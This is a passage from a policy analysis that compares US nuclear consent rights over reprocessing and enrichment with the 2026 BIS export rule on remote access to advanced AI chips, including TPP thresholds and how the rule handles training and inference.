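The processing steps that need consent can all bring material closer to being usable in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days if it started with plutonium metal. Reprocessing therefore cuts the remaining time from months to weeks. Enrichment also shortens the time for uranium, which the agency estimates at three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium and days or weeks for highly enriched uranium.

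Converting plutonium oxide into metal is neither reprocessing nor enrichment, but it shortens the time needed to make a weapon from weeks to days. The statute requires approval for this conversion as one of its "other alterations." The condition on storage applies even if nobody processes the material further. The United States wants a say in which buildings hold separated plutonium because the slowest part of making a weapon is already done.

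Congress did not require consent for running a reactor, although that is what creates the plutonium. The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive fuel, and a right to approve reactor operation would have given Washington control over its partners' electricity. Agreements usually provide that irradiation does not count as altering the material. Without that exception, a utility might need American approval to put partly used fuel back into its reactor.

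Reprocessing is also a practical trigger for requiring consent. It takes a special plant with thick walls and remotely operated machinery, so a utility can't start by accident and can make its request well in advance. Consent is required regardless of who owns the utility or why it wants the plutonium. US officials consider those questions when they decide on the request, along with whether they would have "timely warning" of a diversion.

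### Looking for a similar step in computing

Training seems the closest counterpart to reprocessing, because it produces something lasting and potentially dangerous. A government could require consent for training but not for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Nuclear law similarly requires no consent for generating electricity.

The physical difference between the two is much smaller than between running a reactor and dissolving its fuel. A common estimate for language models is

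training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

inference operations ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and *T* is the number of tokens the finished model processes. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Inference takes about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so it has used as much computing as the training did once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens.

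The same chips can do both training and inference and can switch between them within a day. Developers have also made the two harder to tell apart by training models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the system adjusts its weights according to the results. Much of the computing in such a training run is inference.

The reprocessing clause has no minimum quantity, but a training rule without one would cover a lot of harmless work, such as a student training a small model for a thesis. The minimum could be set by the total operations in a training run or by the number of chips in use at once. These give different results, because a company using 700 chips for a year does more computing than one using 5,000 for a month.

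The type of model is harder to use as a trigger for consent. A model that helps design viruses deserves more attention than one that recommends films, but developers may not know what a general-purpose model can do until they have trained it, and the data center operator usually knows even less. A reprocessing plant's output, by contrast, is predictable before the plant starts running, because the chemistry determines it.

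The tenant's identity is easier for an operator to find out, although owners can hide behind other companies. But an operator who knows who the tenant is still doesn't know what the tenant is doing with the chips. BIS still based its rule on identity, combined with an amount of computing power, and used the type of model only for an exemption.

In the Federal Register text of its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about computing power usable "for training or running of advanced SI models". The agency uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order. The rule's stated concern therefore covers both training and inference.

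### What Section 744.24 covers

The central provision of the remote access rule is Section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered items if the supplier knows that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a US arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), lists 24 embargoed destinations, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Lebanon and Venezuela. (The National Law Review counts 22.)

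The provision mainly covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, which have the control-list numbers 3A090 and 4A090. It also covers related software and technology, as well as products that contain such chips but are listed elsewhere, often because they use encryption. Morrison Foerster notes that the provision excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory fitted beside an accelerator, even though it is listed under 3A090.

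The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies. The National Law Review explains that the provision does not apply to computing power rented from data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to be in place before it can rent 800 H100s in Norway could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering Section 744.24.

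An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between two of its buildings if the buildings are linked. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), describes "linked data centers" as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Because the link can be digital, two sites in different countries can count as one, while two neighbouring buildings with separate systems might not.

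The firm also points out that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to unrelated customers. For example, two Chinese companies might each rent 400 H100s from the same operator. Each would have about 6.3 million TPP, but together they would have almost 12.7 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its background discussion to computing power for "an entity", which suggests separate totals, and Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group. A cautious operator would probably combine the totals anyway until BIS clarifies the point.

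The licence requirement for renting through intermediaries applies to some inference as well as training, because it covers tenants that only provide models to a restricted-country company. It also covers tenants that do only part of the training. According to the National Law Review, BIS can extend the requirement to a supplier by notifying it that particular items present an unacceptable risk of restricted use.

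Only commercial recommender systems are exempt, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. Holland & Knight quote a definition that requires a tool to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting content. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A tenant that ran recommendations during the day and trained a chatbot at night would lose the exemption.

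Like the freedom to run a reactor, this exemption permits a familiar commercial use without approval. (BIS does not make this comparison itself.) But a recommender system is exempt only if the supplier submits details of the customer, the computing power and the checks it has made. Katten also found an inconsistency in the rule. The operative text exempts recommender systems, while the introductory discussion allows existing services for them to continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. An operator planning to rely on the exemption would need to ask BIS which version applies.

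### What 12 million TPP means in hardware

TPP measures how fast a chip could work under ideal conditions. Accelerators mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. The formula takes the peak number of these combined operations per second, in trillions, doubles it because each includes a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies by the number of bits used for each number. For Nvidia's H100, working with 8-bit numbers, this gives

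TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying by the number of bits adjusts for chips working faster with less precise numbers. The H100 does half as many operations per second at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, but its TPP is the same.

At 15,832 TPP per H100, a restricted-country company can use 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A 758th would exceed it by 656 TPP. The National Law Review made similar estimates for newer chips.

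| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit becomes stricter in practice as chips improve. Nvidia sells racks of 72 B300s that work as a single system, and four of these racks exceed the limit. A company that rents 700 H100s is below the limit, but if the operator replaces them one for one with B200s, the total rises to 25.2 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

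The framework BIS published in January 2025 included a much larger allowance for small orders. It would have let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That allowance applied to shipments, while the new threshold applies to the computing power a tenant can use.

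The threshold also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 700 for a week does not, although it does more computing. Nuclear law counts the material itself, so the reprocessing clause still applies to a partner that dissolves its fuel slowly. A chip exporter could count chip-hours instead of chips, but then it would learn that a tenant was going to exceed the limit only after the tenant had used most of its allowance.

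### When the use changes after the sale

The rule works as a consent right because it also covers chips already abroad. If an operator switches from ordinary customers to a restricted-country company above the threshold, BIS treats the switch as an in-country transfer and requires a licence first, even if the chips stay in the same racks.

A change in the tenant's ownership could presumably have the same effect. Suppose a Norwegian company rents 2,000 H100s for weather forecasting, and a Chinese group buys the company. The tenant's parent company is now from a restricted country, so continuing to supply the tenant would be a restricted use, even though it still runs the same forecasts. By contrast, a European utility's ordinary use of its nuclear fuel does not become reprocessing when a Chinese group buys the utility.

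BIS advised in January 2009 that rented computing was outside the EAR and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule controls the chips rather than the service itself. A bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far BIS can regulate remote access without the bill.

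BIS had also been more lenient about chips already in use. In May 2026 it issued guidance on an older rule requiring licences to supply companies from restricted countries. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) notes that, under the guidance, data centers that might have received chips without the necessary licence did not have to stop using them until BIS told them to. Six months later, BIS was requiring licences for some uses of chips that operators had acquired lawfully.

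Data centers that were supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The penalty named in the rule is "future export restrictions", which would be serious for an operator that needs the next generation of chips.

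Lawyers have had trouble reconciling this transitional provision with the main licence requirement. The main requirement applies to an export, reexport or transfer, but an operator that continues an existing service may not be making any of these. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The rule also does not define "significant volume", although the firm thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Applying early is safer for an operator renting out 800 H100s, which exceed that threshold. An operator renting out 700 is below it, but has to guess whether "significant" could mean something lower.

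The 90 days apply only to these existing services. Other restricted transactions have needed a licence since the rule took effect. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* suggests that the whole rule starts after 90 days, which could mislead an operator about to take on a new Chinese customer.

### Three uses of the same 5,000 chips

Suppose an operator in Norway has 5,000 H100s, with a combined 79,160,000 TPP. The table compares three ways it could use them. The last column estimates how long each customer would take to complete 10^25 operations, training continuously at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of the chips' peak speed.

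| Use | Aggregate TPP provided to the customer | Licence needed under Section 744.24? | Time to complete 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents 700 chips to a Chinese company | 11,082,400 | No | About 14 months |
| Rents 800 chips to a Chinese company | 12,665,600 | Yes | About 12 months |
| Lets a Norwegian company use all 5,000 to train an advanced model | 79,160,000 | No | About 2 months |

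Only the Chinese company's rental of 800 chips needs a licence, because the rule depends on who benefits from the computing. The Norwegian company has more than six times as much computing power and is certainly training an advanced model, while the Chinese company might be simulating aircraft wings. If consent depended on the activity, as it does for nuclear fuel, the Norwegian training run would be the obvious one to review.

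The Norwegian operator has to ask for a licence because its tenant is Chinese, but BIS reviews applications case by case and can still consider what the tenant wants to do. Nuclear consent takes identity and activity in the opposite order. A Japanese utility has to ask because it wants to reprocess, and the United States then considers what kind of partner Japan is.

The result for the Norwegian company would change if it trained the model on behalf of a Chinese company, and could change if it later provided the model to one. In the second case, the computing power used to serve the Chinese customer would presumably count towards the threshold, but it is less clear whether the 5,000 chips used earlier for training would count too. If they did, a developer could finish training without a licence and learn months later that a sale had changed the legal status of the work.

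The older Section 744.23 produces another odd result because it sets a 50 percent cut-off for a data center's main remote user. The Chinese company renting 700 of the 5,000 chips has only 14 percent. If it rented 700 chips from a data center with 1,200, it would have 58 percent, and the chip supplier would need a licence under that section even though the total was below 12,000,000 TPP.

Shortly before the rule appeared, in November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Norwegian operator applied this limit to its chips, it could rent 2,450 of them to Chinese customers. A single customer renting that many would have almost 39 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold. A percentage limit may keep Chinese companies from dominating a data center, but the computing power they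 can rent grows with the data center's size.

The example assumes that the operator already has its chips and is not in a country for which BIS requires a licence regardless of use, such as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sending the 5,000 chips to a Malaysian operator would generally need a licence even if all its customers were Malaysian, although the rule excludes recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

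### Making the training run the trigger

Several governments have used the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower figure was a rare attempt to combine size with type of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on advanced AI developers uses a threshold of 10^26.

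The executive order also came close to addressing rented chips. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, with 10^26 operations as part of a provisional test for which models counted. But a reporting requirement would not have let the government refuse to allow the training. The now-rescinded BIS control on model weights, which also used the 10^26 figure, required permission to transfer a finished model but not to train one.

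None of these measures gives a chip-exporting state a right to approve training abroad. The state could create one by requiring the operator to obtain its consent before any customer starts a training run above a set size. With the limit at 10^25 operations, the Norwegian company in the example would need consent for its two-month run. The Chinese company with 800 chips would need it only for a run lasting about a year or more. With the limit at 10^26, the Norwegian company could train for about 19 months before reaching it.

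This would be much closer to the nuclear model, because consent would depend on a specified act. Most uses of a data center would not need consent. But the number of operations is a poor predictor of what the resulting model can do, and becomes a worse one over time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. The model applies 37 billion weights to each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of a 10^25 limit and a thirtieth of a 10^26 limit, yet DeepSeek presented the result as comparable to leading closed models of the time.

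BIS's threshold would not have prevented a repeat of that run either. A company with 757 H100s could use 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months without exceeding it. V3 was no longer near the frontier by late 2026, so the threshold may still keep restricted-country companies from matching the largest current runs at foreign data centers. But a government would have to keep lowering a limit based on operations as developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer of them, and each reduction would bring more ordinary work under control. Consent rules for reprocessing need no such revision, because the way plutonium can be used in a bomb does not change.

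A developer could also divide a run among several sites. Large companies already do this for practical reasons. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power, cooling and space of a single data center. Google has introduced a network design that treats a campus of facilities as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect more distant sites. BIS's linked-data-center clause fits this arrangement well because a single company generally knows which sites it has connected.

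It fits less well if a tenant does the linking. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators, or 2,800 chips and 44 million TPP in all, with each operator below the limit. In ordinary parallel training, the chips share their corrections after every step, which is slow over long distances because even light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before combining the results. Whether or not the four sites legally count as linked, no operator would see the whole run unless the tenant disclosed it. A limit on total operations would have the same weakness, and the developer could also move a partly trained model from one operator to the next.

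A consent right limited to training would also fail to cover inference, even if regulators could measure every training run perfectly. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the BIS rule as a step to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. But the harms that BIS lists, including cyber-espionage and disinformation, come from running models. A company could train a model on Chinese chips, or download one that another developer has published, and rent American chips only for inference.

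The amount of inference matters because a company with more chips can run more copies of the same model. If the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier example runs at 10 percent of the chips' peak speed, the 757 H100s just below BIS's threshold could process about 16 billion tokens a day, and ten times as many chips could process ten times as much. BIS's capacity limit restricts this expansion for restricted-country companies without requiring the operator to distinguish training from inference. Applying the same limit to every tenant would create a general licensing system for large data centers, the kind of control over ordinary use that Congress avoided when it chose not to require consent for running reactors.

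## Approval case by case, approval in advance, and giving up the activity

A government that requires consent for certain uses of its exports can judge each request when it arrives, or approve a whole programme years ahead so that the partner can plan. It can also ask the partner to give up the activity, which leaves nothing to approve. The United States has tried all three approaches with nuclear partners, and BIS has used or drafted rough equivalents for chips.

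### How Washington handles a single request

American officials call an approval under an existing nuclear agreement a subsequent arrangement, because it comes after the agreement. The term also covers arrangements for storing spent fuel, guarding it or applying safeguards to it. When a partner asks to reprocess US-obligated fuel, Section 131 requires these steps, as Kerr and Nikitin set them out:

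1. The Energy Department consults the State and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If any of these agencies thinks the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the Secretary of State has 60 days to write an unclassified assessment, and the Energy Secretary must wait for it.
2. The Energy Secretary finds in writing that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security".
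3. The department publishes the finding and a notice of the arrangement in the Federal Register, then waits at least 15 days.
4. The Energy Secretary reports the reasons for the approval to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and waits for 15 days of continuous session. In an emergency, the President can reduce this to 15 calendar days. This step also applies to sending fuel to a third country for reprocessing, and to later retransfers of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium.
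5. If the plant is a newer one, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also find that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

The committees receive a report but do not vote on it. Congress could stop an approval only by passing a law within a few weeks, probably over a veto.

The finding on proliferation risk contains the most disputed words in the procedure. The Secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the country could turn the diverted material into a bomb. By the IAEA's estimates, a state with pure plutonium compounds could do that in one to three weeks, so a warning after ten days might be too late. Greenberg points out that the IAEA aims only to detect a diversion within the time needed to make a weapon, while Congress wanted some of that time left for a response.

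For plants that had reprocessed power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, the Energy Secretary only has to "attempt to ensure" timely warning. This includes Tokai-mura, which began reprocessing in 1977, but a new Japanese plant would have to meet the full test.

Officials have disagreed about what the timely warning test measures. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, one of the law's main sponsors, concluded that it was essentially technical and measured how fast a country could make a bomb and how soon anyone would notice. When the Reagan administration assessed Japan in 1987, it considered many other factors, including political and trade indicators. Greenberg objects that the Secretaries already weigh politics when they judge the overall risk of proliferation, so including it in the warning test would add nothing. That reading of the words is persuasive, but Congress made timely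 warning the "foremost consideration" and not an absolute condition, so the Secretaries could presumably still approve a plant that did poorly on the test.

A similar test for chips would be whether BIS would learn of an unapproved training run before it finished. A run of 10^25 operations would take about two months on the 5,000 H100s in the Norwegian example, so BIS would have that long to detect it. After that, the developer could copy the weights abroad within hours, and a warning would come too late.

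### Japan: from single approvals to thirty years

Japan's August 1978 request to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom was the first officials approved under Section 131. The Carter administration insisted on deciding such requests one at a time, telling Congress that this let it apply the law's criteria in each case. Japan continued to get separate approvals until 1988.

President Reagan had changed the general policy long before then. In July 1981 he announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, where it posed no proliferation risk. A year later the State Department offered long-term approvals for particular programmes.

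Sweden and Norway were the first to receive advance approval, in 1984. For thirty years they could send spent fuel to La Hague in France or Sellafield in the United Kingdom without asking again. Greenberg thinks these agreements set a bad precedent but acknowledges that they were narrow. The agreements covered two plants, both in countries that already had nuclear weapons, and did not approve the return of the separated plutonium to Scandinavia.

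The agreement that took effect with Japan in 1988 went much further. It let Japan reprocess spent fuel on its own territory, including in plants that did not yet exist. Construction of the largest, at Rokkasho, began in 1993, and the plant had not opened thirty years later. The agreement also gave advance consent for sending spent fuel to Europe, and a separate thirty-year approval covered bringing the plutonium back by sea. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department opposed the agreement, but the Senate rejected a resolution against it by 53 votes to 30.

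The United States can suspend the consent it has given Japan, but only in "the most extreme circumstances", by a decision at the highest level of government, and for the shortest time necessary. Greenberg considers the clause unworkable. He may be overstating this, since a president who seriously feared a Japanese bomb would probably find the circumstances extreme enough. The clause does rule out using consent for smaller purposes, such as delaying an approval until Japan reduces its plutonium stock.

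The thirty years ended in July 2018. The agreement has continued since then and will stay in force until one side terminates it.

### Did Congress allow consent in advance?

Greenberg argues that it did not. In his view, an agreement that requires American consent but grants it for thirty years has the same effect as one that doesn't require consent. He also cites Section 131, which requires officials to compare the risk after an approval with the risk "at the time that approval is requested". They can do this for fuel that is about to enter a plant, but hardly for fuel that will enter one in 25 years. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made much the same point about Japan in 1988. It did not think anyone could vouch for a partner's technical abilities, the state of safeguards and the political relationship over three decades, although it did not rule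 out every long-term consent.

The argument for advance consent is that the partner needs to plan. A large reprocessing plant takes a decade or more to build and costs billions of dollars. If its customers need American approval for each batch of fuel, the owner cannot know whether the plant will have enough to process. The partner also has a reason to buy its next reactor from a supplier that sets fewer conditions, and the United States would then have no consent right over the new fuel.

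Defenders of advance consent can also point to the text. Section 123 requires "prior approval" but does not specify how long before the act it must come, so an approval given in 1988 for reprocessing in 2010 is prior. Greenberg can answer that Congress described subsequent arrangements as specific approvals made later under an agreement. For the period before existing plants were upgraded, the House committee even wanted officials to approve reprocessing only where a partner could show a compelling need, such as a severe shortage of storage for spent fuel, and no partner can show such a shortage thirty years ahead. Greenberg seems to have the better argument on both the wording and the history.

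The legal objection has made no practical difference. When opponents challenged the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), a federal court dismissed the case as a political question without deciding whether the agreements were lawful. Congress then allowed the Japanese agreement to take effect, followed in 1996 by an even broader one with Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Greenberg conceded in 2019 that this record, together with the courts' habit of deferring to agencies when statutes were unclear, would protect the policy. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 by overruling its *Chevron* decision, but Congress's record of accepting the agreements remains, and challengers would still have difficulty getting a court to hear the case.

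### India and South Korea: consent with conditions

India had argued with the United States for decades over used fuel from its Tarapur reactors, and it wanted permission to reprocess written into its 2008 agreement. It got this on condition that it first build a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. The subsequent arrangement, which the two governments signed on 30 July 2010, sets out procedures for two new plants and lets American officials visit them to see how India protects the material.

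Under a special rule for India, Congress had 30 days of continuous session to block the arrangement by joint resolution, and did not. If India wants to reprocess the fuel at another plant, it needs a new arrangement, which also goes to Congress. The United States therefore no longer approves each batch of fuel, but it still has a say over each plant. That say matters more in India than in Japan, because India also has reprocessing plants outside safeguards, some of which have supplied its weapons programme.

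South Korea asked for advance consent similar to Japan's but got a more limited version. Its 2015 agreement allows certain research on spent fuel at named facilities, including the first stage of pyroprocessing, a method of separating used fuel in molten salt. For anything further, and for enriching uranium to less than 20 percent, the agreement provides for consultations in a joint high-level commission, followed by a written decision. The agreement runs for 20 years instead of the usual 30, until November 2035, and then renews every five years.

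The South Korean government reopened the matter in its 2025 talks with the Trump administration. The United States said in a joint fact sheet that November that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing agreement and American law. This is a notable change of attitude, but the fact sheet is not a subsequent arrangement and does not give South Korea consent to do either. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed the 2015 agreement as current.

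### The UAE: renouncing enrichment and reprocessing

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates instead agreed not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory or carry out either activity there. If it breaks this promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand its exports back.

The UAE's promise not to enrich or reprocess gives the United States more control than a consent right would. A consent right covers only US-obligated material, so a country could in principle buy an enrichment plant from another supplier and enrich its own uranium there without asking the United States. The UAE's promise covers uranium and plutonium from any source. It is also easier to apply, because any enrichment or reprocessing plant would break it, and officials do not have to work out whose material is inside.

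A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, but few governments wanted to follow it. In December 2013 the Obama administration decided not to demand the same promise from every country. Vietnam's agreement, concluded the next year, states only an intention, in its preamble, to rely on the international market for fuel.

The UAE protected itself against being the only country in its region to make this concession. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), a minute to its agreement promises terms "no less favorable" than those of any other country in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on changing its own.

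### Saudi Arabia: leaving the question open

That neighbour may be Saudi Arabia. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a cooperation agreement and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement on 22 July 2026. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that the cooperation agreement would last 30 years and opens the way for American AP1000 reactors.

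The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement bans neither enrichment nor reprocessing. It also does not oblige the United States to supply technology for them, according to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. Nour Eid explains in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. President Trump has said that there will be no enrichment, but ABC News's *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reports officials saying that the agreement leaves it possible. Both statements can be true while the United States withholds its approval, which a later president could still grant.

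The text of the agreement is now public as a House document. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) had earlier described the document that lawmakers received on 24 August as classified, which would be very unusual. Two side letters remain classified, and senators from both parties have asked the administration to release them. Senator Jeff Merkley, the Oregon Democrat leading the opposition, says he has read the letters and sees no reason to keep them secret, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

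The bilateral safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. Under a 2019 law, a president who wants nuclear cooperation with a new partner that has no Additional Protocol must send Congress a report justifying it, then wait 90 days before submitting the proliferation assessment. The administration delivered its report in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. AGSI notes that the bilateral arrangement covers only installations under the agreement, so it would not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia bought elsewhere.

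As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not blocked the agreement and a Senate vote was days away. Merkley and Edward Markey of Massachusetts had introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Congressional aides expected a close result but doubted that opponents could override a veto. The 90-day review began on 14 September and ends on 13 December (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026), though WPXI gives the end date as 14 December.

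Even then, the agreement takes effect only when the two governments exchange diplomatic letters. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first normalize relations with Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, a condition that is not in the agreement. Democrats will control both houses from January, and the resolution's sponsors have promised to keep trying to stop or tighten the deal.

The agreement therefore leaves the question of enrichment for later, whereas the UAE settled it in 2009. Saudi Arabia can still ask for enrichment, which the United States can refuse.

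### Licences, quotas and approved lists for chips

Chip exporters and data center operators mostly deal with case-by-case approval, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for licences under Section 744.24.

Waiting for an answer costs a chip owner more than it costs a utility. Spent fuel has to cool in a pool for years anyway, so a six-month delay does little harm unless the pool is full. But 800 H100s, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, cost $24 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each month they sit idle waiting for a licence costs the operator $400,000. The operator can rent them to someone else in the meantime, but then has to keep the Chinese customer waiting until they are free.

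BIS added a second licence requirement in November 2026 that depends on the country instead of the customer. It applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers transfers within those countries, and that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. An operator in Chile that needs no country licence today may therefore need one for its next order.

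Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the company sending the chips reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without applying to BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The American company still needs a licence under Section 744.24 to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

This goes beyond advance consent in one respect, because BIS does not vet the recipient before the chips arrive. The treatment of the UAE is closer to the nuclear practice of naming approved plants. According to Holland & Knight, chips going to the UAE need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. BIS can examine those companies once and let them trade among themselves, but a transaction with even one unapproved buyer or middleman still needs a licence.

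The most ambitious form of advance approval was the validated end-user authorization, which BIS extended to data centers in 2024. A company that passed a review could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In its January 2025 framework, BIS divided the scheme in two.

Universal authorization was open to companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied and partner countries. One approval covered data centers in most of the world, but the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled computing power in the United States and those partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 250,000 outside the United States and the partner countries, with at most 70,000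 in any one country, such as Malaysia. It would have had to build in at least four of these other countries to use its whole allowance.

Companies from other countries could get national authorization unless their country was under an arms embargo. Each authorization covered one country. It used a rising quota instead of percentages, reaching the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2026.

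Under these limits, companies would have known years ahead how much they could build and where, and no single country outside the group could have accumulated too much of a universal company's capacity. But BIS controlled where the chips went more than what customers did with them, much as if the United States had limited how many reactors a partner could have without controlling the fuel.

The scheme also proved much less predictable than it looked. BIS abandoned the framework four months after publishing it, and the November 2026 rule removed the data center authorization. Japan's consent has lasted since 1988 because the United States gave it in an agreement with another government. A company that relies on a regulation depends on the agency's current policy, which the agency can change on its own.

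The table compares the nuclear and chip forms. The pairings are analogies based on how the rules work, and BIS has not made them.

| Form | Nuclear example | Chip example | What the exporting state controls | What the holder can plan on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | Japan, 1978–1988 | Licence under Section 744.24 | Every restricted use | Very little before the answer |
| Approved places or companies | India, 2010 | Preapproved entities in the UAE | Who or what is on the list | Free use by those on the list |
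| Approved programme | Japan, 1988 | Universal authorization, now removed | The outer limits | Everything within the limits |
| Exclusion with reports | None of the cases above | US-headquartered recipients in five countries | The conditions of the exclusion | No country licence while the rule lasts |
| Renunciation | UAE, 2009 | An operator's promise to take no restricted-country customers | The whole activity | That the activity is ruled out |

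An operator that made the promise in the last row would lose some business, but it would not have to measure each customer's computing power against the threshold. It would still have to find out who owns its customers.

### How long an approval for chips should last

Thirty years is a reasonable term for nuclear cooperation because reactors can run for sixty years and the plutonium in their fuel lasts for thousands. Large cloud companies, by contrast, typically write off their servers over about five or six years.

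Officials writing a thirty-year consent for computing in 1996 could not have picked a sensible limit for the machines their successors would face by the time the consent expired in 2026. The world's fastest supercomputer in 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, filled a large room and performed just over one trillion high-precision calculations per second. A single H100 chip can do about thirty times as many.

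The choice between a limit in chips and a limit in TPP would also matter. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, and the B300 of 2025 has about eleven times as much. A consent for 10,000 chips would therefore have allowed about eleven times as much computing power once B300s replaced A100s. A limit in TPP would instead allow fewer chips with each generation, so the two governments would soon be renegotiating either way.

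Greenberg's objection to long-term consents is therefore even stronger for chips than for plutonium, especially because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

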